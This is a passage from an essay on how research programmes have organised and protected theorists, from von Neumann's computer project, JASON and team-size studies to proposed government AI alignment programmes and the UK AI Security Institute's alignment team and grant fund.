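By late 1945 von Neumann wanted to build a computer of his own. He could raise money in Washington without much difficulty, but he also needed permission from the Institute, which was committed to theory. The University of Chicago offered him a new institute of applied mathematics, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered him the chair of its mathematics department. His colleagues did not want to lose him, so they agreed to the computer and consoled themselves that it might be useful in research.

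According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*, a guide to its archives, the Institute gave the project money, staff and a building, but the Army, the Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Commission paid most of the cost. The files contain Army contracts that each covered about two or three years. The project therefore had to keep renewing its funding, although its director had a job for life.

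The staff were mostly engineers, a new kind of employee for the Institute. Von Neumann tried to hire Eckert, but Eckert preferred to start a company with Mauchly, so von Neumann hired Julian Bigelow, who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. The team began in the boiler room of the Institute's main building. As Bigelow described it, von Neumann put half-finished ideas on a blackboard and Goldstine turned them into something usable. When von Neumann had only a vague idea of how to build a part, Bigelow designed an experimental circuit and his group tested it, so there were very few steps between an idea and an experiment.

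Building the machine took much longer than designing it on paper. Von Neumann, Goldstine and Arthur Burks published the logical design in June 1946, but the machine began regular calculations only in the summer of 1951. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Electronic Computer Project* lists a progress report from the engineers every six months from January 1947 to January 1949, then none until September 1951.

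The reports had more influence than the machine. The Institute made the design freely available, and other laboratories started building from it. The Computer History Museum's *The First Generation* lists a computer in Sydney and the IBM 701, of which IBM built 19, among the resulting machines. RAND's Johnniac and the first computer at Los Alamos were also based on the design, so two of von Neumann's clients got working computers that drew on what he had learned partly from them. By contrast, the ENIAC group had broken up over patents in 1946, when a new director of research at the University of Pennsylvania demanded that Eckert and Mauchly sign away their rights, and they left.

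Von Neumann chose weather forecasting as the main scientific test of the computer. The forecaster divides a map into a grid and enters a measurement at each point. The equations of fluid flow then give the change at each point over the next hour or so, and repeating the calculation eventually gives tomorrow's weather. Lewis Fry Richardson had tried this by hand during the First World War and got a wildly wrong answer. The full equations are difficult to use partly because they also describe sound waves and other fast disturbances that have little to do with the weather but require very short time steps to follow.

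Jule Charney, who led the project's meteorologists, found simplified equations that left out the fast disturbances. In 1950 his group tested them on ENIAC because the Institute's own machine was not ready. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate, but by 1955 the American weather services were making regular forecasts by computer. A faster machine alone would not have been enough, because someone first had to decide which parts of the physics to ignore.

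The project declined quickly after von Neumann left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955. Charney moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the following year. Von Neumann died of cancer in February 1957, and that summer the Institute handed the computer over to Princeton University. A final technical report followed in June 1958.

The Institute explained that the machine was no longer an object of "advanced study", The Harvard Crimson reported that November. The original problems had needed someone like von Neumann, but companies were now improving on the design, and the Institute did not want to maintain a laboratory instrument. Freeman Dyson, a physicist on the faculty, later called the loss of the computer group a disaster for science.

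The Institute had good reason to give up the machine, which was out of date, but much less reason to let the group go, since Charney and his colleagues still had plenty of theory to do and did it elsewhere. Most of the professors had never wanted engineers and had accepted the project to keep von Neumann. The Institute's commitment to pure theory left him free to consult, but it also meant that his staff had no secure place there once he had gone.

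### JASON

In January 1960 about 20 physicists, most of them theorists, set up JASON to advise the American government while keeping their university posts. The name comes from the Greek myth and is not an acronym. According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), members have top-secret clearances and meet for about six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, where they answer questions from five to ten government agencies. They choose new members themselves and can stay for decades.

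JASON at first worked only for the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, on questions about missile defence and nuclear test bans. In the 1970s the Navy, the CIA, NASA and the new Department of Energy also became sponsors. JASON added computer scientists, oceanographers and, in the 1990s, biologists, and it ran sessions to teach physicists to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half of its members were physicists.

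JASON accepts only specific, answerable questions, and it gives technical answers, not policy advice. For example, when the Army wanted a tank gun that would fire shells along electrified rails, JASON found that such a gun could outperform ordinary artillery but making it small enough for a tank "would require too many miracles", in Finkbeiner's words, and the Pentagon ended the programme. In 1995 JASON concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without exploding any, which helped President Clinton sign a treaty banning tests. But JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its advice, and at least half of its studies are classified, so outsiders can check only a few of its successes.

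The government has twice nearly shut JASON down. In 2002 DARPA told it to accept three new members. JASON replied that the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA cut off its funding. According to the Nautilus Institute, the Defense Department was then providing $1.5 million a year, and the Department of Energy and other agencies another $2.25 million. Within a few months the office directly above DARPA gave JASON a new contract.

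The second crisis showed how much JASON depended on a single contract. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, explains that the Pentagon had an umbrella contract with MITRE, a non-profit company that handles JASON's administration, and that any agency could order a study under it. The contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019, and three days earlier the Pentagon announced that it would not award another. It offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left the other agencies unable to order theirs. The office responsible refused to explain the decision.

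Defense Daily reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, stepped in with a $5 million contract. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019). The Pentagon then requested no money to carry it out, so the House of Representatives added $3 million. In 2021 the Pentagon signed a new five-year umbrella contract with MITRE, the only bidder, for up to $47 million.

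JASON was still operating in 2026, with about 70 members. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, an entry in a database of government contracts, records that in May the Pentagon was looking for an organisation to run the group after the umbrella contract expired on 27 August. A separate HigherGov entry lists an order providing up to $7.0 million for administrative support until the end of February 2027.

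Other outside advisers have fared worse than JASON. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of them, and the Pentagon decided to replace two of its science and innovation boards with a single new one (Defense One, 2026). The government can't dismiss JASON's members because it didn't appoint them. It can stop ordering studies from JASON, but several agencies and probably Congress would have to be persuaded to stop too.

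JASON has much less control over who reads its work. Congress asked it to study how plutonium ages inside nuclear weapons, which affects whether the NNSA needs to spend many billions of dollars making new plutonium cores. JASON finished the study in March 2026. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, requested the unclassified summary, the NNSA sent a copy with everything blacked out, as the group reports in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026).

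The NNSA released the summary in August but withheld the full report. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that JASON found the changes so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON also encouraged the agency to keep building up its capacity to make new cores, in case ageing causes problems later, so both critics and supporters of the programme can quote its findings. The NNSA had partly justified its plans with a two-page JASON assessment that urged it to restart production "expeditiously". JASON produced that assessment in 2019, the same year the NNSA rescued it. Nothing suggests that the money affected either conclusion, but the arrangement left JASON dependent on an agency whose programme it was judging.

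### How much of a theorist the government gets

If all 70 members of JASON came for the full six weeks, they would supply 420 person-weeks, about as much as nine people full-time for a year. The real figure is lower, and Finkbeiner found that getting members to attend regularly was the group's biggest challenge. They earned $850 a day in 2004 and could have made ten times as much in industry, and every summer in La Jolla took time from their own research and families. Some came for only four days a week or skipped years, which annoyed the others because much of the value came from long arguments.

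Six weeks is long enough to find the flaw in a rail gun, but probably too short for work like Richard Bellman's on dynamic programming, which took years to become useful. JASON also accepts only well-defined questions, which excludes much conceptual work. An alignment programme could reasonably ask such a group whether a particular safety test measures what its designers think it does, but asking what "safe" should mean would be much less likely to work.

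Breadth is the better reason to hire people from outside. JASON's members can compare what they see in one secret programme with what they know from another, or from open science, while the specialists inside may have nobody to tell them they are wrong. Von Neumann could make such comparisons across half a dozen organisations at once, but hardly anyone else could have, and a programme that relies on finding someone like him is taking a large risk. JASON reduces that risk by drawing on dozens of people, and its long-serving members give its sponsors some of the continuity that the Institute's computer project lost when von Neumann left.

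A professor at an endowed institute can work on one idea for years, but he chooses the idea. Von Neumann was already working on fluid flow when Los Alamos needed it. Kurt Gödel had the same freedom at the Institute and worked on logic, cosmology and philosophy, none of which the military had asked for. A government that relies on outside theorists can use only what they have already chosen to learn, and in a new field there may be very few people to call in.

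## Whether protection caused the results

People remember Los Alamos, Bell Labs, RAND and the Institute for Advanced Study because their theorists succeeded, so their histories cannot show how often protected groups succeed. The four also offered different kinds of protection. Bethe's division at Los Alamos had rank and access to information but hardly any free time, while the Institute's professors had free time but no host programme. Even if protection helped all four, it probably helped them in different ways.

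### Four rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that these places hired exceptional people who would have done important work anywhere. John Nash and Claude Shannon, for instance, began their best-known work before RAND and Bell Labs hired them. To separate the effects of talent and protection, we would need to compare equally able people with and without protection, or the same person in both situations.

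Albert Einstein's career is a crude version of the second comparison. In 1905 he published special relativity and several other major results while working six days a week as a patent examiner in Bern. From 1933 until his death in 1955, the Institute left him free to work on whatever he liked. He spent most of that time looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one. So someone of his ability could do major work without protection and fail with it. But this doesn't show that freedom harmed him, since he was 26 in 1905 and 54 when he reached Princeton, and the later problem may have been much harder.

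War and emigration could also explain the results. Bethe and three of his eight group leaders in August 1945 (Peierls, Weisskopf and Placzek) came from Central Europe, and the war brought them together with the best American physicists. If this explains the results, places without émigrés should have done worse, but Bell Labs researchers produced the transistor and Shannon's theory while the company was still known for not hiring scientists from abroad. Emigration could still explain much of what happened at Los Alamos and Princeton.

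The fields may also have been ready for these discoveries, so that someone was about to make them anyway. The test is whether other people reached the same results independently. Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, did so for linear programming. A Soviet plywood trust asked him in 1938 how to divide its work among different machines, and in 1939 he published a general method, eight years before George Dantzig devised the simplex method. Soviet planners made little use of it for about two decades, so even when a field was ready for a discovery, people did not necessarily apply it. Shannon's case is less clear. Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar measure of information in 1948, but not the theorem about the capacity of a noisy channel.

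Finally, people forget protected groups that produce little. Suppose four of 40 protected theory groups became famous, as did 40 of 400 unprotected ones. The success rate is one in ten for both, but someone who read only the histories of the four famous protected groups would find protection and success together every time. Avoiding this bias requires a list of groups drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as every group that received a theory contract from a ministry in one year, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

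### A protected group that drifted and an unprotected one that succeeded

The Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies is a less famous protected group. The Irish government founded it in 1940, partly on the model of the institute in Princeton. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had already won a Nobel prize, led its School of Theoretical Physics, which also attracted Walter Heitler, another leading émigré. In January 1947 Schrödinger announced that he had found a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. Newspapers around the world reported it, but Einstein was unimpressed and the theory led nowhere.

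Schrödinger returned to Vienna in 1956. His most influential work in Dublin was probably a set of public lectures in 1943, published as *What Is Life?*, which encouraged several physicists to take up biology. The school did respectable work and still exists, but it produced nothing in physics comparable to Shannon's theory or dynamic programming, despite having protection, émigrés and at least one exceptional theorist. It had no large host programme to bring it problems, and the war cut it off from most other physicists.

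The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University had much less protection. It existed from 1942 to 1945 to answer questions from the American armed forces. A navy officer, Captain Garret Schuyler, complained that ammunition tests used far too many rounds, because an experienced officer could often tell the result long before the end. Two members, W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, tried to turn this into a rule for stopping tests early, and in 1943 they took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

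Wald solved this by updating a ratio after every item. The ratio is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good. Suppose a good batch has 5% defective items and a bad one 20%. Each defective item multiplies the ratio by 4 (20 ÷ 5), and each sound item multiplies it by about 0.84 (80 ÷ 95). To keep the risk of error at about 5% either way, the inspector rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Three defective items in a row are enough to reject the batch, and 18 sound ones in a row to accept it. Wald's method often needed about half as many observations as a test of fixed length, and it became the basis of a new branch of statistics, sequential analysis.

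The Columbia group is also a famous success, so it is not evidence of how often unprotected groups do well. But it shows that a service request can lead to important theory within months. Like Bethe's theorists, Wald had a well-posed question and colleagues who understood it.

### Whether small teams do more original work

Large databases reduce the problem of forgotten groups because they also record papers that had little influence. The best-known study of this kind is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), which covered more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Nature published a later version in 2019 that covered more than 65 million.

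Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a paper had turned attention away from the work it built on. The disruption index they used sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

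D runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when nobody cites the references. Suppose a paper has one reference. Of ten later papers, six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the reference. Then D = (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, which makes the paper fairly disruptive.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, their average rank on this index fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for subject, about two-thirds of the effect remained, so differences in talent do not explain all of it.

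The same study found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from several leading government agencies. This result is less famous but matters more to a government programme. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers might be too cautious, or that a funded proposal might commit a small team to its original plan. They didn't test these explanations, but either one, if true, would be a reason to give a theory group block funding.

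### Criticism of the disruption index

The index depends heavily on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example also cited a second, popular reference. One of the six later papers that had counted as citing only that paper also cites the new reference, and ten other papers cite only the new reference. The score falls to (5 − 3)/20 = 0.1, although the paper's ideas are the same. Large teams tend to cite more references, so they may score lower for this reason alone.

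Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, studied 7.8 million articles, counting citations for five years after publication. After accounting for reference lists and citation counts, they found that disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that small teams' work takes longer to attract attention, and found that the advantage of small teams returned when they counted citations for ten years or more.

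Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the disagreement by running every version of the analysis they considered reasonable. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 with complete reference records, mostly in biology and medicine. Small teams had a statistically significant advantage in 58 of 60 versions, but even the largest estimate was less than 2% of a standard deviation for each added member. On average, a team of two scored about 5% of a standard deviation higher than a team of seven, while the gap between an author at the 90th percentile for disruption and the median author was 30%. If these figures are right, whom a founder hires matters much more than whether the group has five people or eight.

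The dispute started again in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which analysed 47 million papers. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references so that teams of every size had similar reference lists, large teams scored as more disruptive than small ones. They also proposed a new index that scores each reference separately and averages the results. In the example, the original reference scores 0.4 and the popular one (7 − 1)/18 = 0.33, so adding the second reference lowers the paper's score only to 0.37. On this index, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better than the old one at identifying prize-winning papers.

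*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) replied within weeks that the new index labels nearly every important paper disruptive. A reference gets a negative score only if more than half of the papers citing the new work also cite that reference. An obscure reference has too few citations to meet that condition, so a paper with many obscure references scores high whatever it contributed. Of 107 Nobel prize-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 had positive scores on the new one. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references, teams were still more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas.

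Both sides have found real faults in the other's measure. Lingfei Wu is an author of the original study and of both replies, so Leibel and Bornmann's small estimate is probably the best guide for now. These studies define a team as the authors listed on a paper, so none of them measures theory groups directly. Shannon's 1948 paper counts as the work of a one-person team, although Bell Labs employed thousands of people. A large programme can contain many small teams in this sense. The case for keeping a theory group small depends mainly on the time and effort that communication and training take.

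### Who does the thinking in a team

Some researchers think how a team divides its work matters as well as its size. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used 89,575 statements in which authors reported what each of them had done. They counted an author as a leader for tasks such as conceiving, supervising or writing, and estimated the share of leaders in another 16 million papers. Teams with a larger share of leaders produced more novel and disruptive work than hierarchical teams of the same size. This also held when the researchers followed the same person from one team to another, though they could not establish the cause.

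Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, found the opposite with a narrower definition. They counted only authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments", and teams with more such authors produced less disruptive papers. About three-quarters of the papers they studied were in clinical medicine or biomedical research. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, point out that the two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about hierarchy.

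Both findings could be right if teams do best when a few people define the problem and many help interpret and write up the results. That would fit Los Alamos, where a few people had settled the governing equation before Bethe's groups divided up the calculations. But both studies rely on the disputed index, so this is only a guess.

Two other recent studies found benefits in mixing people from different places. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that large teams avoid much of the usual loss of disruptiveness when they connect separate research communities. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) reports that, at facilities where visiting scientists work with permanent staff, teams led by a mixture of the two produced the most novel work, but the effect became negative once staff held more than about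 64% of the leading roles. A theory group could get a similar mixture by retaining consultants.

### Studies of secure funding and secure jobs

The closest statistical test of protection comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, gives selected scientists long-term support with few conditions, while grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) last three to five years and have more specific aims. According to MIT News, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso followed a group of 73 scientists, chosen by HHMI in 1993–1995, until 2006. They compared this group with two similarly accomplished groups funded by the NIH: 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a special NIH award for promising projects.

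The HHMI scientists did better, which is evidence that talent does not explain everything. But HHMI chose them partly for their promise, and the economists could match scientists on promise only as far as it showed in their past records. The blog Nintil calls the reported effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the approach would work beyond a small elite. The doubt about scale matters less for a theory group, which would be small and selective.

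Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, studied 12,611 American academics from five years before they received permanent posts to five years after. About two-thirds took up at least one new subject afterwards, and nearly all continued at least one old one. Their papers became more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways, but less likely to be among the most cited 5%. In mathematics, probably the closest field to a theory group's work, the number of papers also fell. Novelty rose gradually, without a clear break at the promotion, so age or experience may explain part of the change. Still, more novel papers and fewer highly cited ones are roughly what we would expect if security encourages people to take risks, since most risky ideas fail.

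### What a founder may infer

A founder can be confident that protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for important theory. Wald did important theory at the military's request, and Einstein and Schrödinger had years of freedom without finding the theory they wanted. Leibel and Bornmann's results make it fairly likely that choosing the right people matters more than the exact size of the group.

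Long, secure support plausibly leads able people to try riskier ideas and sometimes produces better results, though this is less certain. The evidence comes mainly from biologists and university professors, who choose their own problems and can publish what they find. Theorists in a secret government programme might respond differently. There is much less reason to think protection explains the size of the famous successes. Talent, timing and the problems the host provided also contributed, as did AT&T's monopoly at Bell Labs, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

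A founder may not need much certainty that protection caused the results, because theory costs little compared with the rest of a large programme, as research did at Bell Labs. Losing the theorists' time matters more than the money. If only a few dozen people can do the work, each one whom the programme protects is unavailable to experimenters who need help, and at Los Alamos such help often made theory useful.

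A large programme could also give the next founder better evidence than the histories of four famous groups. It could identify more qualified groups than it can protect, choose at random which ones to protect, and keep records of all of them, including those that produce nothing.

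## Government alignment programmes, proposed and tried

No government yet runs an alignment programme on the scale of a national project, so the programme a theory group would join exists only in proposals. Most of these proposals discuss data centres, oversight and budgets in some detail but hardly mention theorists. The closest thing to a real trial was in Britain, where a government institute built a small alignment team and then lost its leaders to a new nonprofit in 2026.

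### What the proposals say about theorists

Van Merwijk's 2022 post, in which he doubted that 40 top scientists could solve alignment in a few years, gives theory more weight than the others. He imagined, but did not recommend, a project that starts only once officials and scientists agree that some company will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. The project has tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of leading AI scientists, many more assistants, and a limited set of concepts and tools that already amount to a rough plan for building an aligned system.

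That last condition means much of the conceptual work has to come before the project. He thought few top scientists would have wanted to join a project that started in 2022, and that even very large sums would have failed because people did not agree on what the problem was. He wanted researchers to use the time beforehand to make the danger clear enough to convince those scientists, and to narrow the possible approaches until a large staff could develop one quickly.

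A commenter on the post argued, and Van Merwijk agreed, that the theory of the atomic bomb had been far more advanced than alignment theory is. For a uranium bomb, the two main unknowns were the critical mass and how fast the plants could separate uranium-235. Dividing the critical mass by the separation rate gives the time needed. Early estimates of the critical mass differed by a factor of about ten, so the answer could have been one year or ten, but everyone knew which number they had to find, whereas alignment theorists have no such number.

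His order of events may be politically unrealistic, because governments tend to spend this much only once they see an emergency. The theorists would then have to do the preparatory work while thousands of other people waited for it or went ahead without it.

Samuel Hammond wanted the American government to start much sooner. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, which the Foundation for American Innovation (2023) published, he gave the project five tasks:

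- Bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules.
- Build highly secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks.
- Compel the companies to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
- Give outside scientists access to large models so that they can study how the models work inside.
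- Provide computing power for the government's own AI models.

Officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the work. Hammond wanted them to build models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, to discover dangerous behaviour years before such models became commercial. He thought several billion dollars would be enough to start, and compared this with the $24 billion, in today's money, that the original Manhattan Project cost.

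Most of the alignment research Hammond describes is experimental. Some of the data centres would serve as a "jobs program" for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which he calls labour-intensive. He mentions that OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in the older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of what a neuron did. Hammond also notes that a single neuron may not have a meaning of its own. A jobs programme could examine more neurons, but it would not much speed up the conceptual work of deciding what to explain instead.

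Hammond thought independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center should have significant influence over the project's priorities, or even run it. The money could go to competitions and short projects like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or to new organisations that each tackle one problem. Neither option would give theorists block funding, because someone would have to specify the problem before they started.

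In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. This proposal has had the most official attention, though it is not about alignment. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that the Apollo moon programme was a better model because it was public, civilian and useful to many industries. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen was a former diplomat working at RAND. They estimated that each programme cost about 0.4% of the American economy a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today. This is much more than Hammond's figure because they scaled the cost to the size of the economy, whereas he adjusted the total only for inflation.

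Two of Chessen and Martell's seven aims could support a theory group. They want the government to fund technical approaches that companies neglect, and to spend heavily on safety and security research. But their examples of that research are protecting expensive models from theft, preventing serious accidents and testing for threats to national security, and they do not ask whether anyone knows what to test for.

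An open programme would suit theorists better than a secret one. RAND's mathematicians needed security clearances even for unclassified work. A civilian programme could let most theorists publish freely and require clearances only for the few who need to see companies' unreleased models.

Only one of the proposals describes how a programme would organise its alignment researchers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which draws on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the American government has taken over AGI development and asks how to make that less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it should happen. She proposes a safety and alignment team made up of sub-teams, one for each research agenda, because nobody knows which agenda will work. The sub-teams would meet regularly to discuss results, and could merge if one direction looked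 especially promising.

This is a sensible response to uncertainty about direction, but it starts from researchers' existing agendas. One of her examples is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Someone who suspected that several agendas shared a mistaken definition would not belong to any sub-team. Conway's warning about dividing a design too early applies here, although regular meetings would help.

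Hastings-Woodhouse is more useful on how to handle bad news from researchers. Her first priority for the project is to keep assessing how hard alignment is, which would give theorists a permanent question that matters to the project's leaders. She proposes that technical staff could object to a decision anonymously through a representative, and managers would have to resolve the objection, not only record it. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Under rules like these, a theorist whose result embarrassed the sponsor would have a formal way to raise it, which Noll did not have at Bell Labs.

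She would also make technical teams report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever they increased computing power by a set amount or found a dangerous ability. These reports are about what the models can do, and it would be a mistake to apply the same timetable to work on definitions and proofs. She does not separate theorists from experimenters, so a manager following her plan might make that mistake.

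### Whether the Manhattan Project is a good model

American officials freely compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called it "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She thinks three parts of the comparison need more scrutiny: who controls the technology, how to make it safe, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

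Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy partly helpful for thinking about control. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Leaving so much to one person is dangerous in both cases. But a released model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it, whereas a nuclear weapon kills directly. She concludes that the American government needs to create time and space to deal with these threats.

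The Trinity test could show whether the bomb worked, but no single test could show how a model will behave once millions of people are using it. Theorists in an alignment programme would therefore have to help decide what evidence is good enough.

*Against historic normalization*, by the historian Adam Tooze (2026), makes the broader complaint that people who feel uncertain look to history and tend to come back with a story whose unstated conclusion is reassuring. The Manhattan Project is reassuring because its scientists built the bomb in a little over two years at Los Alamos. A founder who copies its organisation could easily assume, without noticing, that alignment can also be solved on a schedule. Neither critic gives a reason to reject a particular arrangement such as Bethe's seat on the governing board, which may be worth copying even if AI is nothing like a bomb.

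### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a national AI research programme, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is to use AI for science. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. It began at the Department of Energy, which built a shared platform of computers, data and AI tools. More than 15 agencies now take part. In July 2026 the administration announced over $5 billion in commitments and 278 selected projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

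The announcement lists 18 challenges, none of them about alignment. They include the causes of chronic disease, the reliability of the electricity grid, new materials and the design of nuclear weapon components. The stated goal is to double what American research and development produces.

The mission is still a good guide to what an American alignment programme might look like, because officials would probably reuse an existing organisation. Agencies set practical challenges, researchers propose projects, and officials choose among them. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6% succeeded. The largest award, $60 million, went to Prometheus, a three-year project that will use AI to help design, license, build and run nuclear reactors. A theorist who can't yet state the right question would do badly in this competition.

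At about the same time, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published a report that would suit theorists much better. It recommends moving federal research money from universities to individual scientists and AI-based research systems. One of its models is a National Institutes of Health award that pays a scientist up to $700,000 a year for five years without requiring a detailed experimental plan. The full $3.5 million would support a theorist and several colleagues for all five years. Agencies with at least $3 billion in research authority had 90 days to say how they would carry out the report's recommendations.

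But awards to individuals would not by themselves create a theory group inside a programme. The winners would have time and money, like the professors at the Institute for Advanced Study, but no host to bring them problems or show them unreleased models.

The American agency with the most relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that this left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head. Mervin Kelly at Bell Labs and Frank Collbohm at RAND protected their researchers for many years, which a director who stays three months can't do.

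### An alignment team inside the British government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies the risks of advanced AI and advises the British government about them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he joined because he thought coordination between AI developers and the rest of society needed more people.

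Irving led the alignment team's research. According to a 2025 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, the team was part of a "Solutions Group" with two others, one working to prevent misuse and one to prevent harm from models even if they are misaligned. The advertised post was outside the government's usual pay framework for technical staff, so the institute had some freedom to compete for specialists.

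The team also ran a grant fund, the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* dates its launch to a week after the White House had called for similar research funding, in July 2025. Applicants could ask for up to £1 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set out a fast timetable:

| Step | Planned date in 2025 |
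|---|---|
| Fund opens | 30 July |
| Deadline for first-stage applications | 10 September |
| First-stage results | 17 September |
| Deadline for full applications, after four weeks' work with a "research sponsor" | 15 October |
| Funding decisions | 5–19 November |

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Irving wrote on social media that he and the alignment team had reviewed them. They found about 100 very promising but needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. At half an hour per application, one person would have needed ten full working weeks to read them all, and the timetable allowed one week. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals for the second stage.

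New partners, including Microsoft and an Australian government agency, helped close the gap. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, although its models are among those the research is meant to make safe. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million and announced the first 60 grants, averaging about £450,000, to projects in eight countries. The team's former members later gave the total as £30 million.

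The fund let a small team support far more people than it could have hired, and the 800 applications must have given the team an unusually good view of the field. But the British researchers spent a lot of time finding partners, judging proposals and running a competition alongside their own research, whereas Los Alamos spared Bethe's theorists from administrative work.

Irving's own work changed in a similar way. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that at first about 80% of his technical advice was on one narrow subject, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). By the end, only 20% was on a narrow subject, alignment, and he divided the other 80% among most of the institute's research teams. In his first few days he had also helped word the Seoul Commitments, an international agreement in which AI companies made safety promises.

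Irving enjoyed the variety and thought the advice mattered. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, so his institute could get independent researchers' findings heard when the researchers could not do so alone. This is the best argument for putting alignment researchers inside a government. It also means that the people who understand alignment best will be in demand for other work. In Irving's case nobody seems to have objected, and no rule reserved his time for alignment.

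Irving told 80,000 Hours that the AI Security Institute found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. Pay may be one reason. The institute's advertisement for an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, on a team that tests models for misalignment, offered between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. That is good pay for a British civil servant but far below what leading AI companies offer experienced researchers. A shortage of senior researchers would affect a theory group more than most teams.

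### Why the leaders left

Irving says he left for family reasons. His partner wanted to be back in the United States, and he thought he could do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. He called his job at the institute his favourite so far, stayed on as an adviser and encouraged other senior researchers to apply for his post.

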